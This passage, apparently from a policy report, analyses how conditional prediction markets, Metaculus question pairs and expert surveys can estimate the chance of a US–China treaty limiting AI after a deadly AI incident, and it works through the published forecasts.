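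Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, proves that under a logarithmic rule, a bet on event A given event B leaves the market's probability of B unchanged, and that only logarithmic rules have this property. An expert on US–China relations can therefore correct P(T|I) without changing the market's estimate of the probability of an AI disaster.

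The same program can cover many events and accept bets on any combination of them, which makes the market combinatorial. This is hard to compute because 30 yes-or-no events have more than a billion combinations. Sun and colleagues kept the calculations manageable with a Bayesian network, a map of which events directly depend on which others. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, funded two such markets. Hanson, Twardy and colleagues (2016) report in *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* that the first, DAGGRE, covered foreign events from September 2011 to May 2013, with about 100 claims at a time and 300 users a month. They planned its successor, SciCast, for about 1,000 claims in science and technology. A market like DAGGRE would suit the treaty question well because traders could also link it to elections, export controls or a crisis over Taiwan.

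### Conditional pairs

A conditional pair on Metaculus consists of a parent question, the condition, and a child question, the outcome. Forecasters enter probabilities instead of trading shares at a price. In the treaty example, a forecaster might enter 30% for a treaty if the incident happens and 10% if it does not. When the parent resolves, Metaculus annuls the forecast for the case that did not occur. Once the child resolves, it scores the other forecast as it would on an ordinary question. If an incident happens in 2028 and the two countries have not signed by the end of 2032, Metaculus scores the 30% forecast against a "no" and annuls the 10% forecast.

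A forecaster who believes the probability is 30% still does best to answer 30% when the question might be annulled. Under a proper scoring rule, an honest forecast maximises the expected score if the incident happens, and the forecast isn't scored otherwise. But the possibility of annulment weakens the incentive to think hard, as it does in a refund market. If the incident has a 5% chance, the "if yes" forecast will count only one time in 20.

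The pair that linked TikTok to a US–China AI treaty has already gone through the whole process. It was part of Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023), a tournament that ran from October 2023 to the end of 2024 and added one conditional question a week. The parent question was Metaculus' *Will the United States government either ban TikTok or force a sale*, with a deadline of 2025, and the child question was whether there would be a treaty between the two countries by 2025. Metaculus recorded forecasts from only 11 people on the pair, compared with 107 on the parent alone.

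| | Forecast of a treaty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the US bans TikTok or forces a sale | 1% | Resolved No |
| If it does neither | 5% | Annulled |

The forecasters thought a treaty was less likely if Washington acted against TikTok, perhaps because they saw this as a sign of worse relations. The conditional gap was minus 4 percentage points. The parent question resolved Yes, the year ended without a treaty, and Metaculus scored the 1% forecast.

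We learn very little from that score. Under a logarithmic rule, a forecaster who said 1% loses 0.010 points when no treaty follows, and one who said 5% loses 0.051. Both did well, and one result is not enough to determine which forecast was better. The 5% forecast for the other case received no score, so the gap between the two forecasts, the reason for pairing the questions, remains untested.

The parent probably resolved Yes because of the divest-or-ban law. Good Judgment Open's *Will ByteDance announce an agreement to sell TikTok to an entity* (2025) dates the law's signing to 24 April 2024, which left only about eight months for a treaty. The same page records that President Trump extended the deadline for a sale again in June 2025. Manifold's market, whose condition was that the ban "takes effect", resolved N/A a few weeks later, so the same law probably met one platform's condition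 but not the other's.

Another Metaculus pair reverses the order, with limits as the condition and AI progress as the outcome. Its parent question was whether the United States would restrict computing power before 2026, and its child was when AI systems would become capable of developing AI software. On Metaculus, the parent must be a yes-or-no question, but the child can be a date or a number. For those children, forecasters enter a range of possibilities for each answer to the parent.

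The 12 forecasters on Metaculus expected the milestone on 13 July 2028 with limits and on 10 April 2027 without them. The 15-month difference roughly indicates how much delay they associated with limits. The United States did not restrict computing power in time, so Metaculus annulled the 2028 forecast. The 2027 forecast was still open in June 2026, but even if it proved exactly right, it would not show whether limits would have delayed the milestone. The pair also concerned limits set by one country, so it cannot substitute for forecasts of a treaty's effect.

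### Which platforms offer conditional questions in 2026

Metaculus still had at least that one pair open in mid-2026. On Manifold, anyone who opens a market can make the question conditional and cancel the market if the condition isn't met, although the displayed probability then depends on the creator cancelling as promised.

The large real-money exchanges have moved towards contracts on joint outcomes, mainly for sports. *Polymarket Opens Parlays to Everyone as Kalshi Starts Charging Makers* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that Polymarket's US exchange opened parlays to all users on 21 August 2026 and that Kalshi also offers them. A parlay pays only if several outcomes all happen, so a parlay on an incident and a treaty would be the first of the four contracts above. Dividing its price by the price of a contract on the incident alone would give P(T|I).

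Such a parlay would be hard to price because its value depends on the correlation between the two events. If incidents and treaties were unrelated, it would be worth 20% of 14 cents, or 2.8 cents. In the example, correlation raises that to 6 cents. Tupikova calls correlation "the whole risk in pricing a parlay". Kalshi now charges fees to traders who post parlay prices, but exempts parlays on unrelated American football results, which are the safest to price. Parlay buyers also lose money on average, which suggests that the prices are too high. If a buyer had to pay 7 cents for the 6-cent contract, the implied P(T|I) would rise from 30% to 35%.

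*ParlayMarket*, a 2026 proposal, tries to solve the pricing problem with an automated market maker. The market maker derives the prices of single events and parlays from one joint probability distribution, which it updates as people trade. This would prevent the contradictions that can arise when separate traders price each contract, but the market would still need traders who know something about treaties. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Mantic Monday* argued in early 2026 that platforms have little reason to work on conditional and long-term questions while sports betting is so profitable.

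Cryptocurrency projects run another group of conditional markets. Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* (October 2026) reports that decision markets governed $50.5 million across 22 DAOs, which are online organisations coordinated through blockchain software. Galaxy is a crypto company with a commercial interest in the field. It also describes "impact markets", which were nearing a full launch. *Prediction Markets’ Next Frontier*, also from Galaxy, explains that these would estimate an asset's price if some event happened, such as the value of Nvidia if a particular candidate won an election. An impact market could price Nvidia's shares if the US and China signed a treaty, but the treaty would again be the condition.

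To get a forecast of P(T|I) for a treaty, anyone could propose a pair on Metaculus. According to Metaculus, the parent and child must both already exist as questions on the site, and either can come from a group of related questions. The question on whether the US and China will sign an AI treaty before 2030 could serve as the child. A treaty that only monitors AI development would also count, so the result would be a forecast of something easier to achieve than binding limits.

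## Why the data are sparse and what can be done about it

A new conditional pair on Metaculus would probably attract few forecasters. In October 2025, Metaculus had 22 people forecasting whether the US and China would be party to an AI treaty and 26 forecasting whether they would sign one. On the same page, 627 people had forecast when AI systems will write programs that can program AIs.

Forecasting questions that link an AI incident or capability milestone to an international agreement are so rare that a count has to rely on similar questions. The closest in form is Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024), which asks whether the policy response will be insufficient. Manifold's *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?* is about AI companies rather than states. It resolves yes if a single event makes several of them shift sharply towards alignment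 research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* includes an effective international moratorium as one possible answer.

| Question | Date of count | Participants | Forecast | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China AI treaty, if the US acts against TikTok or not (Metaculus) | After resolution | 11 | 1% if yes, 5% if no | An AI trigger |
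| US and China party to an AI treaty by 2030 (Metaculus) | October 2025 | 22 | 16% | Any trigger |
| US and China sign an AI treaty by 2030 (Metaculus) | October 2025 | 26 | 26% | Any trigger |
| Insufficient response if AI kills over a million (Metaculus) | October 2025 | 34 | 78% | An agreement |
| Moratorium on frontier AI by the end of 2033 (Manifold) | March 2026 | 9 (3,300 in play money) | 23% | Any trigger |
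| Warning shot before 20 October 2026 (Manifold) | December 2025 | 69 (5,252 in play money) | 18% | An agreement |
| Moratorium as the reason humanity survives to 2035 (Manifold) | September 2025 | 28 (2,716 in play money) | 17% | An AI trigger |

These numbers grow slowly. The warning-shot market had 67 traders in April 2025, according to Manifold, so it gained two in about eight months.

Real-money traders have shown no more interest. Struct's *Will Trump announce a US-China AI safety channel*, which tracks a Polymarket contract with a deadline of 22 May 2026, recorded seven traders and $72 of volume while the contract was open. Other subjects attract far more money. Gouker (2026) reports in *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings* that Kalshi traded about $142 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly half of it in parlays. Sports, cryptocurrency prices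 and elections make up over 80% of Polymarket's volume, according to Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?*

Forecasting questions about only the trigger or only the legal response can attract many participants. Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, which covers only the trigger, had 135 forecasters in January 2025. A Polymarket contract on domestic law, tracked in Struct's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, had 597 traders and about $96,000 of volume in June 2026.

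### Rare triggers

The "if yes" forecast in a conditional question can be scored only if the trigger occurs, so most of the effort is wasted when the trigger is unlikely. If someone answers ten questions with independent triggers, each 10% likely, on average one answer will be scored, and there is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that none will.

A forecaster who wants 20 scored answers therefore needs about 200 such questions, and about 280 to be 95% sure of getting them. Even 20 answers allow only a crude test. If the forecaster gives a treaty a 30% chance in all 20 cases and that figure is right, between 3 and 9 treaties will follow about nine times in ten. If the true chance is 20%, the number will still fall in that range about four times in five.

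This arithmetic assumes that the triggers are independent, but questions about AI often share a trigger. Ten questions might be about what follows the same AI disaster, such as a treaty, a joint statement or a new agency. The average number of scored answers is still one, but there is a 10% chance that all ten are scored and a 90% chance that none is. With 200 questions spread over 20 independent triggers, the chance of having no scored answers is 12%, compared with practically zero for 200 independent triggers.

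When one crisis triggers ten forecasts, their outcomes all depend on the same governments in the same year, so they are closer to one independent observation than to ten.

If each trigger has a 10% chance of occurring, about nine "if no" forecasts can be scored for every "if yes" forecast. A platform could therefore learn a lot about how well people predict treaties in ordinary times but almost nothing about how well they predict them after a disaster.

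### Long waits and locked-up money

The Metaculus question on whether the US and China will be party to a treaty opened in March 2024 and runs until 2040. By July 2025 only its first part, for 2025, had resolved, and the answer was No. The forecasters scored 98 out of 100 on it because nearly all of them had expected that answer. The question about a million deaths is due to resolve in July 2050, almost 26 years after it opened, which is so slow that few forecasters will learn from their mistakes.

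Long waits also make the forecasts worse. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, an essay by a forecaster at the risk-monitoring group Sentinel, says useful foresight extends perhaps a few years in geopolitics and less in AI. The longer the horizon, the more likely it is that something nobody considered will decide the outcome. The forecaster did not foresee that the Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin would march on Moscow in 2023 or, once the march had begun, that he would turn back.

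On a real-money market, traders also forgo interest on their money while they wait. Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh point out in *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* (2026) that traders in a long contract need to earn at least the risk-free rate, roughly what a safe savings account pays. In the refund market on the model question, a treaty share at 25 cents is underpriced, with an expected profit of 1 cent. But the exchange keeps the 25 cents for about three years, until the end of 2029, even if no incident occurs. In a savings account paying 4% a year, the same 25 cents would earn 3.1 cents over that time.

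So the mistake stays in the price. If an incident happens, the exchange may keep the money until the end of 2032. Taking both cases into account, if savings earn 4% interest, buying a share beats saving only when the share costs less than about 16 cents. Selling requires the trader to put up the rest of the dollar, and beats saving only when the share sells for more than about 62 cents. At any price in between, a trader who knew that 30 cents was right would have no financial reason to correct it.

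Exchanges can remove this cost by paying interest on the money they hold. The Sentinel essay mentions a Polymarket contract on the 2028 US presidential election that pays 4% a year. Metaculus and Manifold don't hold users' dollars, so lost interest cannot explain their low numbers. Their users give up time they could spend on questions that resolve sooner.

### Disputes over wording

Loose criteria add uncertainty to Manifold's warning-shot market. One sentence requires at least two organisations to change direction, while another requires "more than 2". The list of organisations leaves out Anthropic but includes both Google and DeepMind, which Google owns. One commenter suggested that OpenAI's eight-month delay in releasing GPT-4 might count as a shift in behaviour. Another replied that the delay was neither sudden nor the result of a single event. The market's creator promises to settle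 ambiguities in the spirit of the question, so traders have to predict the creator's judgement as well as the behaviour of AI companies.

Questions can also be annulled because they are vague. The creator of the Manifold market on an incident that causes $1 billion in damage or kills 100 people plans to cancel the question for any year that has only borderline cases, according to a comment that Mantic displays. Users had already asked whether a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike would count if a chatbot had written the bug. A reader of *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a comparison of such forecasts, asked whether the roughly $1 trillion effect on technology companies when the Chinese AI model DeepSeek became popular would count.

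Fradkin and colleagues list four things a workable contract needs: an outcome that anyone can check, a data source that will last, protection against manipulation, and enough interest from traders. In their example, a question on whether AI will have "caused" sales of a breakfast cereal to double fails because nobody can observe the cause. A treaty signature is easy to check and hard for a trader to manipulate, but an AI incident is harder to check, so the model question needs three judges.

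### Payouts in a disaster

A bet on a catastrophe is worth little if the winner cannot spend the money. On Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, a commenter argued that in most such cases AI kills everyone. If so, the market effectively covers only cases in which AI kills half a billion people and Manifold can still pay out. A reader of *AI doom markets*, a post promoting several of these questions, called them "mana-weighted polls", after Manifold's play currency, because many traders could not benefit if the answer was yes.

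This could bias a treaty forecast downwards. In the 100 futures, 6 of the 20 incidents lead to a treaty. Assume that 4 of the incidents are so destructive that winnings become worthless, and that 3 of the 6 treaties follow those 4, since governments respond most strongly to the worst disasters. Traders would then care only about the other 16 incidents, 3 of which lead to a treaty, so the price would settle near 19 cents instead of 30.

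With a threshold of 50 deaths, the bias should be small because an exchange would keep operating after nearly every such incident. The bias matters far more for a question about a million deaths. A commenter on a Manifold market about a billion deaths made a similar point and proposed asking instead about a sudden disaster with at least 100 deaths.

### Subsidised markets

Fradkin and colleagues want AI companies, large technology firms and donors to pay for markets on AI's effects, mainly on jobs and wages. A sponsor can offer to trade on both sides of a contract, at the risk of losing money, or can reward other traders for posting offers close to the current price. Polymarket already allows the second kind of sponsorship. They acknowledge that it is unclear how much money a market needs before its prices become informative.

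Hanson's automated market maker gives a rough estimate of how much a sponsor would have to risk to make research on the treaty question worthwhile for traders. Suppose the chance of an incident is 20% and b, which sets the size of the stakes, is $100. A trader who corrects the probability of a treaty given an incident from 20% to 30% then earns 56 cents on average. For the same correction to earn $500, about enough to pay for a day or two of research, b would have to be about $89,000. A sponsor who started with all four combinations of incident or no incident and treaty or no treaty equally likely could then lose up to $123,000. If the chance of an incident were 5%, the possible loss on this one question would be about $490,000.

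Raising b does not solve the interest problem, because the trader's stake grows as fast as the profit. To earn the expected $500, the trader would have to risk about $12,000 for at least three years, for a total return of 4%. A savings account would pay three times as much, so the sponsor would also have to pay interest on deposits.

*Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* suggests a larger scheme that would provide $1 million of liquidity for each of 100 AI questions on Polymarket. Its author thinks this would be worth doing but doubts it is the most efficient use of $100 million. If all 100 were conditional questions, each with a 10% chance of its trigger occurring, the $100 million would yield about ten "if yes" forecasts that could be scored.

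Subsidies can also attract the wrong mix of people. A commenter on the proposal by Fradkin and colleagues warned that a few big sponsors with similar views could produce a price that implies high confidence without adding any new information. For a treaty, officials in Washington and Beijing hold much of the useful information, and many of them probably could not trade on it without breaking the law or their employers' rules.

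Platforms without betting can pay forecasters directly. A Metaculus employee told Fradkin and colleagues in a reply that the site's tournament on labour automation has a $35,000 prize pool and a team of paid professional forecasters. A treaty tournament could work the same way, and forecasters would not have to lock up any money.

### Testing forecasters on events that happen more often

Abaluck proposes that governments regulate AI companies based partly on forecasts by AI "evaluators". The evaluators would have read-only access to the companies' code, training runs and research notes, and would estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. A high estimate would trigger a pause. Because such disasters are too rare to test these estimates, the evaluators would also forecast more frequent "validation events", such as model releases, benchmark results and security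 incidents short of disaster.

To validate evaluators' forecasts, Abaluck would first test whether evaluators with inside information can beat public forecasts of things like release dates, and then test them on developments closer to catastrophe. For example, Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model made the training of a small neural network about 52 times faster, compared with 4 times for a skilled human. An evaluator could predict how later models will do on harder versions of this task before anyone runs the test. In both steps, the evaluators would have to outperform superforecasters or prediction markets on the same questions.

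Forecasters could answer a similar set of questions about steps that might precede a treaty. The trigger might be an AI incident serious enough for a minister to comment on it publicly. Forecasters could then predict whether Washington and Beijing will use their incident channel within a week, discuss the event at their next dialogue, or issue a joint statement within 90 days. If each trigger had an 80% chance of occurring, 25 questions would yield 20 scored answers on average, whereas at 10% it would take 200 questions to yield as many.

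Skill at forecasting small events may not carry over to large ones. Someone can be good at predicting joint statements after a power cut and still be unable to predict what two governments would sign after 50 deaths. Inside information from AI companies would help mostly with capability milestones, since it reveals little about Chinese or American diplomacy. Questions that resolve quickly can also attract few forecasters. The Polymarket contract on a US–China channel had a near deadline and clear criteria, but only seven traders.

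### Scores and checks that need no crisis

A platform could also score annulled forecasts against a later panel's opinion. In 2033, for example, diplomats and historians could estimate how likely a treaty would have been if an AI incident had occurred before 2030. The platform could then score all 200 forecasts in the earlier example, instead of about 20.

But forecasters would have an incentive to predict the panel's view instead of giving their own, the same problem as with the 2030 vote on AI scenarios. Unlike the 2030 panel, the 2033 panel would also be judging a world that never existed, so nobody could show that it was wrong.

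Forecasts can be checked for coherence without convening a panel or waiting for a trigger event. The 135 forecasters on the Metaculus malfunction question put the chance of an incident with 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032 at 75%. In October 2025, another group put the chance of the US and China signing a treaty that controls or monitors AI by 2035 at 40%. Anyone who accepts both estimates must put the chance of such a treaty given such an incident between 20% and 53%.

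The upper limit comes from assuming that all 40 treaties in 100 futures fall among the 75 with an incident, since 40/75 is 53%. The lower limit comes from assuming that all 25 futures without an incident have a treaty, which leaves 15 treaties among the 75, or 20%. This range is wide but still informative. The method fails if the trigger is unlikely. If the incident had only a 10% chance, any value from 0 to 100% would be consistent with 40 treaties in 100 futures.

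Checks like this can show that two forecasts conflict, but not which one is wrong. They also cannot catch errors that are consistent with each other. For example, a forecaster could pass by giving a treaty the same probability with or without a crisis, even if a crisis would triple the chance of one.

### AI forecasters

AI systems can answer thousands of questions, and by late 2026 the best were about as accurate as skilled people on short-range ones. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in Metaculus' summer 2026 tournament. That gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. In the second quarter of 2025 it had been 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot in the summer 2026 tournament.

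Results from ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, are similar. In June 2026, Abaluck's analysis of its data still placed the best models level with the median member of the public and behind superforecasters. A month later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with a company that builds AI forecasters, says he has changed his mind since writing a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

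These results come from questions very unlike the treaty question. The 297 questions in Metaculus' spring 2026 tournament all resolved within about five months. Typical examples were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. A forecaster can answer these largely from recent figures and news, but there are no recent figures on how governments behave after a deadly AI disaster.

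Habits that work on short-term questions may even make conditional forecasts worse. The standard prompt for Metaculus' own bots includes the advice that good forecasters put "extra weight on the status quo outcome". That is sensible over three months. But when a question supposes an unprecedented disaster, the status quo has already broken down, and a model following the prompt may underestimate how far governments would go.

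AI forecasters may also depend on other people's forecasts. *The copier line*, a critique of ForecastBench, finds that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. Staying close to the price is a good strategy on a busy market, but the price on a treaty question with nine traders contains little useful information.

Adding more bots does not solve this. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, a much wider gap than that of the top ten bots. A thousand answers from one model would be even less independent, because they would share its training data and its mistakes.

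AI forecasters clearly save time on conditional questions that are later annulled. At an hour per question, a person would spend 200 hours to get 20 scored answers, while a model could forecast all 200 questions in an afternoon and update the forecasts every week. Metaculus' *FutureEval* already runs major AI models on most of the site's open questions, so the main work left is to write the conditional pairs. Someone could record those forecasts now and score them as triggers occur, but the number of scored answers would still depend on how many separate AI crises happen.

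## What forecasters and experts have estimated

No forecasting platform or expert panel appears to have published a probability that the United States and China will sign binding limits on AI if an AI incident occurs. Existing estimates still give some idea of a reasonable forecast, and the deadlines for a few have already passed.

### The 2023 workshop

The forecasts closest in form to this report's question come from the 2023 Metaculus workshop, where each question received five or six answers. According to Aldred, participants gave a 30% chance that the United States would restrict the computing power allowed in training runs by 2025 if a moderate catastrophe happened first, and a 10% chance if none did. Both probabilities should be lower for a treaty, because the United States can limit its own companies without China's agreement.

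The pair also fits poorly with other numbers from the same workshop. Participants put the chance of a moderate catastrophe by 2030 at 80%. If the risk was constant over time, that implies about 33% by the start of 2025, and the overall chance of restrictions by then would be:

0.33 × 30% + 0.67 × 10% ≈ 17%

Yet participants gave only 15% for restrictions by 2027, a deadline two years later. The discrepancy is small, and different people may have answered the two questions. Medians can also violate the equation for P(T) even when every individual forecaster's estimates satisfy it. Still, the difference between 30% and, say, 25% is too small to support strong conclusions.

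The United States did not introduce the restrictions. A Metaculus question on whether it would do so before 2026, which allowed a year more than the workshop's deadline, resolved No. The workshop's 30% forecast applies if a moderate catastrophe happened, and its 10% forecast applies if none did. Read literally, the workshop's definition of a moderate catastrophe includes disasters unrelated to AI, such as an earthquake that a British minister calls worrying, but participants presumably had AI disasters in mind. On that reading, the 10% forecast probably applies, and it scored well, as any low forecast would have.

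Another forecast did badly. Participants gave a 15% chance that the United States would require companies to report large training runs by 2026. In October 2023, five months after Aldred published the results, President Biden signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to require such reports. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so whether the forecast was wrong might depend on whether the rule had to last. But the government had taken a step that the forecasters thought unlikely, and it had done so without a catastrophe.

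Participants were evenly split on whether three of the largest AI companies would jointly commit before 2027 to limiting what they develop or release. A similar Metaculus question with a deadline one year earlier resolved No.

Workshop participants gave a 16% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty by 2030 requiring mutual transparency over large training runs. The forecast is still open. Such a treaty would not have to limit anything. The forecast is also unconditional, and Aldred gives no separate figures for futures with and without a catastrophe.

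Participants thought a catastrophe would triple the chance of compute restrictions. If it would also triple the chance of this treaty, then with P(I) at 80% and P(T) at 16%, P(T|not I) is about 6% and P(T|I) is about 18%. P(T|I) is barely above the unconditional 16% because the trigger is so likely.

### From alarm to agreement

Also in 2023, the AI governance researcher Oliver Guest estimated how likely an agreement would be following a "risk awareness moment", the point after which concern about extreme AI risks is so high that drastic measures become possible, though not certain. An accident, an influential speech or an unsettling new model could bring about such a moment.

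The agreement Guest had in mind would prohibit training runs likely to produce powerful AI with aims its makers did not intend. Countries would verify compliance with inspections and with monitoring built into chips, and would probably have to keep AI chips away from countries that stayed out. Guest thought it about 90% likely that such an agreement would require a risk awareness moment among policy elites in at least one of the two countries. One might be enough because a frightened government could offer the other something in return for joining.

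Guest then assumed that elites and the public in both countries had reached this point, and that at least ten people were working full time to promote the agreement. He gave a 60% chance that the United States and some allies would then settle informally on what they wanted and, if they did, a 70% chance that serious negotiations with China would follow. Together these give 42%, which he rounded to 40%. He counted negotiations as serious only if they would eventually succeed unless a catastrophe or point of no return came first, so his 40% is close to an estimate of P(T|I) with no deadline.

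He relied on his own weighing of the arguments for both steps, because he could not find a good record of how often proposed agreements come about. He did use past cases to estimate the time needed. The average negotiating time across five groups of agreements, weighted by how relevant he considered each, was 4.5 years. He shortened this to about four years, with a 90% range of two to eight, mainly because he thought fear would make governments hurry. The nuclear inspection agreements of richer countries, which took 9.4 years, raise the average considerably. The other four groups alone average 3.3 years.

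The 40% must be lowered before it can apply to the model question. Suppose an incident in mid-2028 immediately causes a risk awareness moment, four and a half years before the deadline at the end of 2032. If 55% of the eventual agreements came in that time, the chance of one by the deadline would be 22%. If only half of such incidents frightened both countries enough to cause a risk awareness moment, the chance would fall to 11%.

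The model question accepts much weaker limits than Guest's agreement, which raises the estimate because governments might sign them with less alarm and in less time. However, Guest's 40% is conditional on someone campaigning for limits, and the model question has no such condition.

Guest left open whether an agreement could arrive before AI became too dangerous for it to help. A follow-up report estimated at least a 40% chance that there would be enough time. Guest's own estimate was of the chance that frightened governments would negotiate successfully. Someone who accepted both estimates and treated them as independent would put the chance of an agreement in time at 16% or more.

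The follow-up estimated a 44% chance that American policy elites were already having their risk awareness moment in 2023, and a slightly higher chance for Chinese elites. If they were not, it estimated a 60% chance of one by 2026. It then added Guest's four years, although its author would have guessed one or two. It compared the result with forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The median forecast in the literature it used was 2045.

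Forecasts of advanced AI are now much earlier. In October 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected the first general AI system in November 2030. The follow-up used a different milestone, transformative AI, which it defined by its effect on economic growth. But if an agreement takes four years and must come before a system expected in late 2030, the risk awareness moment would need to happen by about the end of 2026. The follow-up's 40% would be hard to defend today unless governments can negotiate faster than Guest thought.

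### Forecasts of a US–China treaty

The longest record of treaty forecasts comes from Metaculus' two unconditional questions about a treaty that "controls or monitors" AI development.

| Reading | Question | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, October 2024 | Party to | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| Metaculus, July 2025 | Party to | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | Party to | 16% | 25% | Not shown |
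| Metaculus, January 2025 | Signed | 35% | 59% | 71% |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | Signed | 26% | 40% | 50% |

Forecasters became more pessimistic during 2025, especially about signing. The forecast for 2040 fell from 71% to 50%, but the number of forecasters rose from 19 to 26 over the same months, and seven newcomers with low estimates could account for much of the drop. Each deadline was also closer, which explains a point or two of the decline for 2030.

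Stricter questions have drawn more forecasters and lower probabilities. In June 2026, 144 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 9% chance that the United States and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. On another Metaculus question, 110 forecasters gave a 5% chance of a treaty limiting AGI before 2030. These are the best available starting points for P(T), because both concern limits and each had more than 100 forecasters. They may be slightly too high for the model question because it requires a legally binding text, or slightly too low because it covers limits on any kind of AI and runs until the end of 2032.

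The gap between this estimate and the 26% for signing is too wide for timing to explain. The 26% also covers treaties that only provide for monitoring AI, and mostly different people answered the two questions. "The Metaculus forecast" of a US–China AI treaty could therefore refer to anything from 5% to 26% for roughly the same date.

Forecasters consider cooperation among allies more likely. In July 2026, a Metaculus forecast drawing on 86 forecasters put the chance of a new international organization focused on AI safety before 2029 at 35%. The organization would need at least three members of the G7, a group of rich democracies, but it wouldn't have to include China or set any limits on AI. The factors listed beside the forecast include the possibility that AI disasters could force governments to cooperate, which raises the probability, and American opposition to international oversight,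 which lowers it. Forecasters' reasoning therefore already includes a possible crisis, even though the question isn't conditional on one, and the 35% doesn't show how much of the estimate depends on it.

### If AI kills a million people

The Metaculus question about a million deaths is conditional on an AI incident. The estimated probability that the policy response would be insufficient was 69% when 22 people had answered, with the middle half of forecasts between 60% and 78%. It was 75% with 23 forecasters and had reached 78% with 34 by October 2025.

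This is a true conditional probability, but neither the 78% nor the remaining 22% is the chance of a treaty. Governments could sign binding limits that forecasters would still call insufficient after so many deaths, or they could respond well through national laws and sign nothing. The 22% can be read as a lower limit on P(T|I) only if an adequate response must include a treaty, and even then it would apply to a disaster 20,000 times deadlier than the model question's threshold.

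The forecast suggests that people who expect a crisis to change policy may not expect the change to be adequate. A forecaster could, without contradiction, put the chance of some treaty after a million deaths at 60% and the chance of an adequate response at 22%.

### A direction is not a probability

The largest survey on how an accident would affect international governance comes from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy think tank. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report 362 responses collected between 30 April and 16 June 2026, of which only 237 were complete. Over 70% of respondents believed a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, and 9% expected minimal effect.

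Respondents also placed AI governance in 2035 on a scale of 0 to 100. In the published results, the low end means each major country runs its own competing system, and the high end means all major countries follow common rules with enforcement. More than 80% chose below 50. The average was 32 and the median 29.

The two findings are compatible because the 70% measures only how many respondents expect an accident to make governance more coherent, not the size of the change they expect. If all 362 respondents thought an accident would raise the chance of a binding treaty from 2% to 3%, the survey would show 100% expecting more coherence. The result would be the same if they all thought the chance would rise from 2% to 90%.

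Respondents' expectations for 2035 must also include the chance that an accident happens before then. If the average respondent thought an accident had a 50% chance, an overall score of 32 could combine 40 in futures with an accident and 24 in futures without one:

0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 24 = 32

If respondents thought an accident was 80% likely, the average score after one could not exceed 40, since even with a score of 0 in futures without an accident, the overall average would be 0.8 × 40 = 32. Accidents could then help considerably and still leave governance in the fragmented half of the scale. This calculation assumes each answer was an average over possible futures. Some respondents may instead have scored the single future they found most likely, in which case an accident they considered improbable would hardly have affected their score.

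A coherence score of 40 does not mean a 40% chance of a treaty. Countries could score well above the average through shared technical standards, and a narrow US–China ban on one dangerous practice might hardly raise the score.

The sample suits questions about diplomacy better than questions about AI. The Council recruited its own members and people from a network of foreign policy institutes. Among respondents who described themselves, 73% reported strong familiarity with international relations or global governance, but only 39% did so for technical developments in AI. About 84% were based in North America and 3% in East Asia and the Pacific, so the survey mostly reflects opinion on one side of any US–China negotiation.

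In Brandt and Segal's survey, more respondents named a bilateral agreement between the United States and China as the likeliest catalyst for a binding multilateral treaty than named any other option. However, 53% expected a US–China conflict to fragment governance. An accident that one country blamed on the other might therefore push states both toward a treaty and toward fragmented governance, but the survey treated accidents and conflict as separate events.

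### How likely the trigger is

The best estimates of P(I) come from the ninth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, run from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The panel initially included 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public alongside the experts. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%.

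The panel also estimated when the event would happen if it happened at all. Experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. Multiplying gives a rough unconditional forecast for each date:

| | By 2031 | By 2035 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 16% | 31% | 62% |
| Superforecasters | 18% | 35% | 70% |

The model question covers only incidents from 2027 to 2029. The experts' 16% applies to the four and a half years from the survey to the start of 2031. If that probability is spread evenly, about 10% falls in 2027 to 2029, and the stricter test of causation would lower it slightly. This is half the 20% used in the earlier examples of 100 futures.

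These numbers, with one more assumption borrowed from the workshop, show roughly what the published forecasts imply. Suppose P(I) is 10% and an incident triples the chance of a treaty. If P(T) is 9%, as in the Metaculus forecast of an agreement before 2029, then P(T|not I) is 7.5% and P(T|I) is 22.5%. If P(T) is 5%, P(T|I) is 12.5%.

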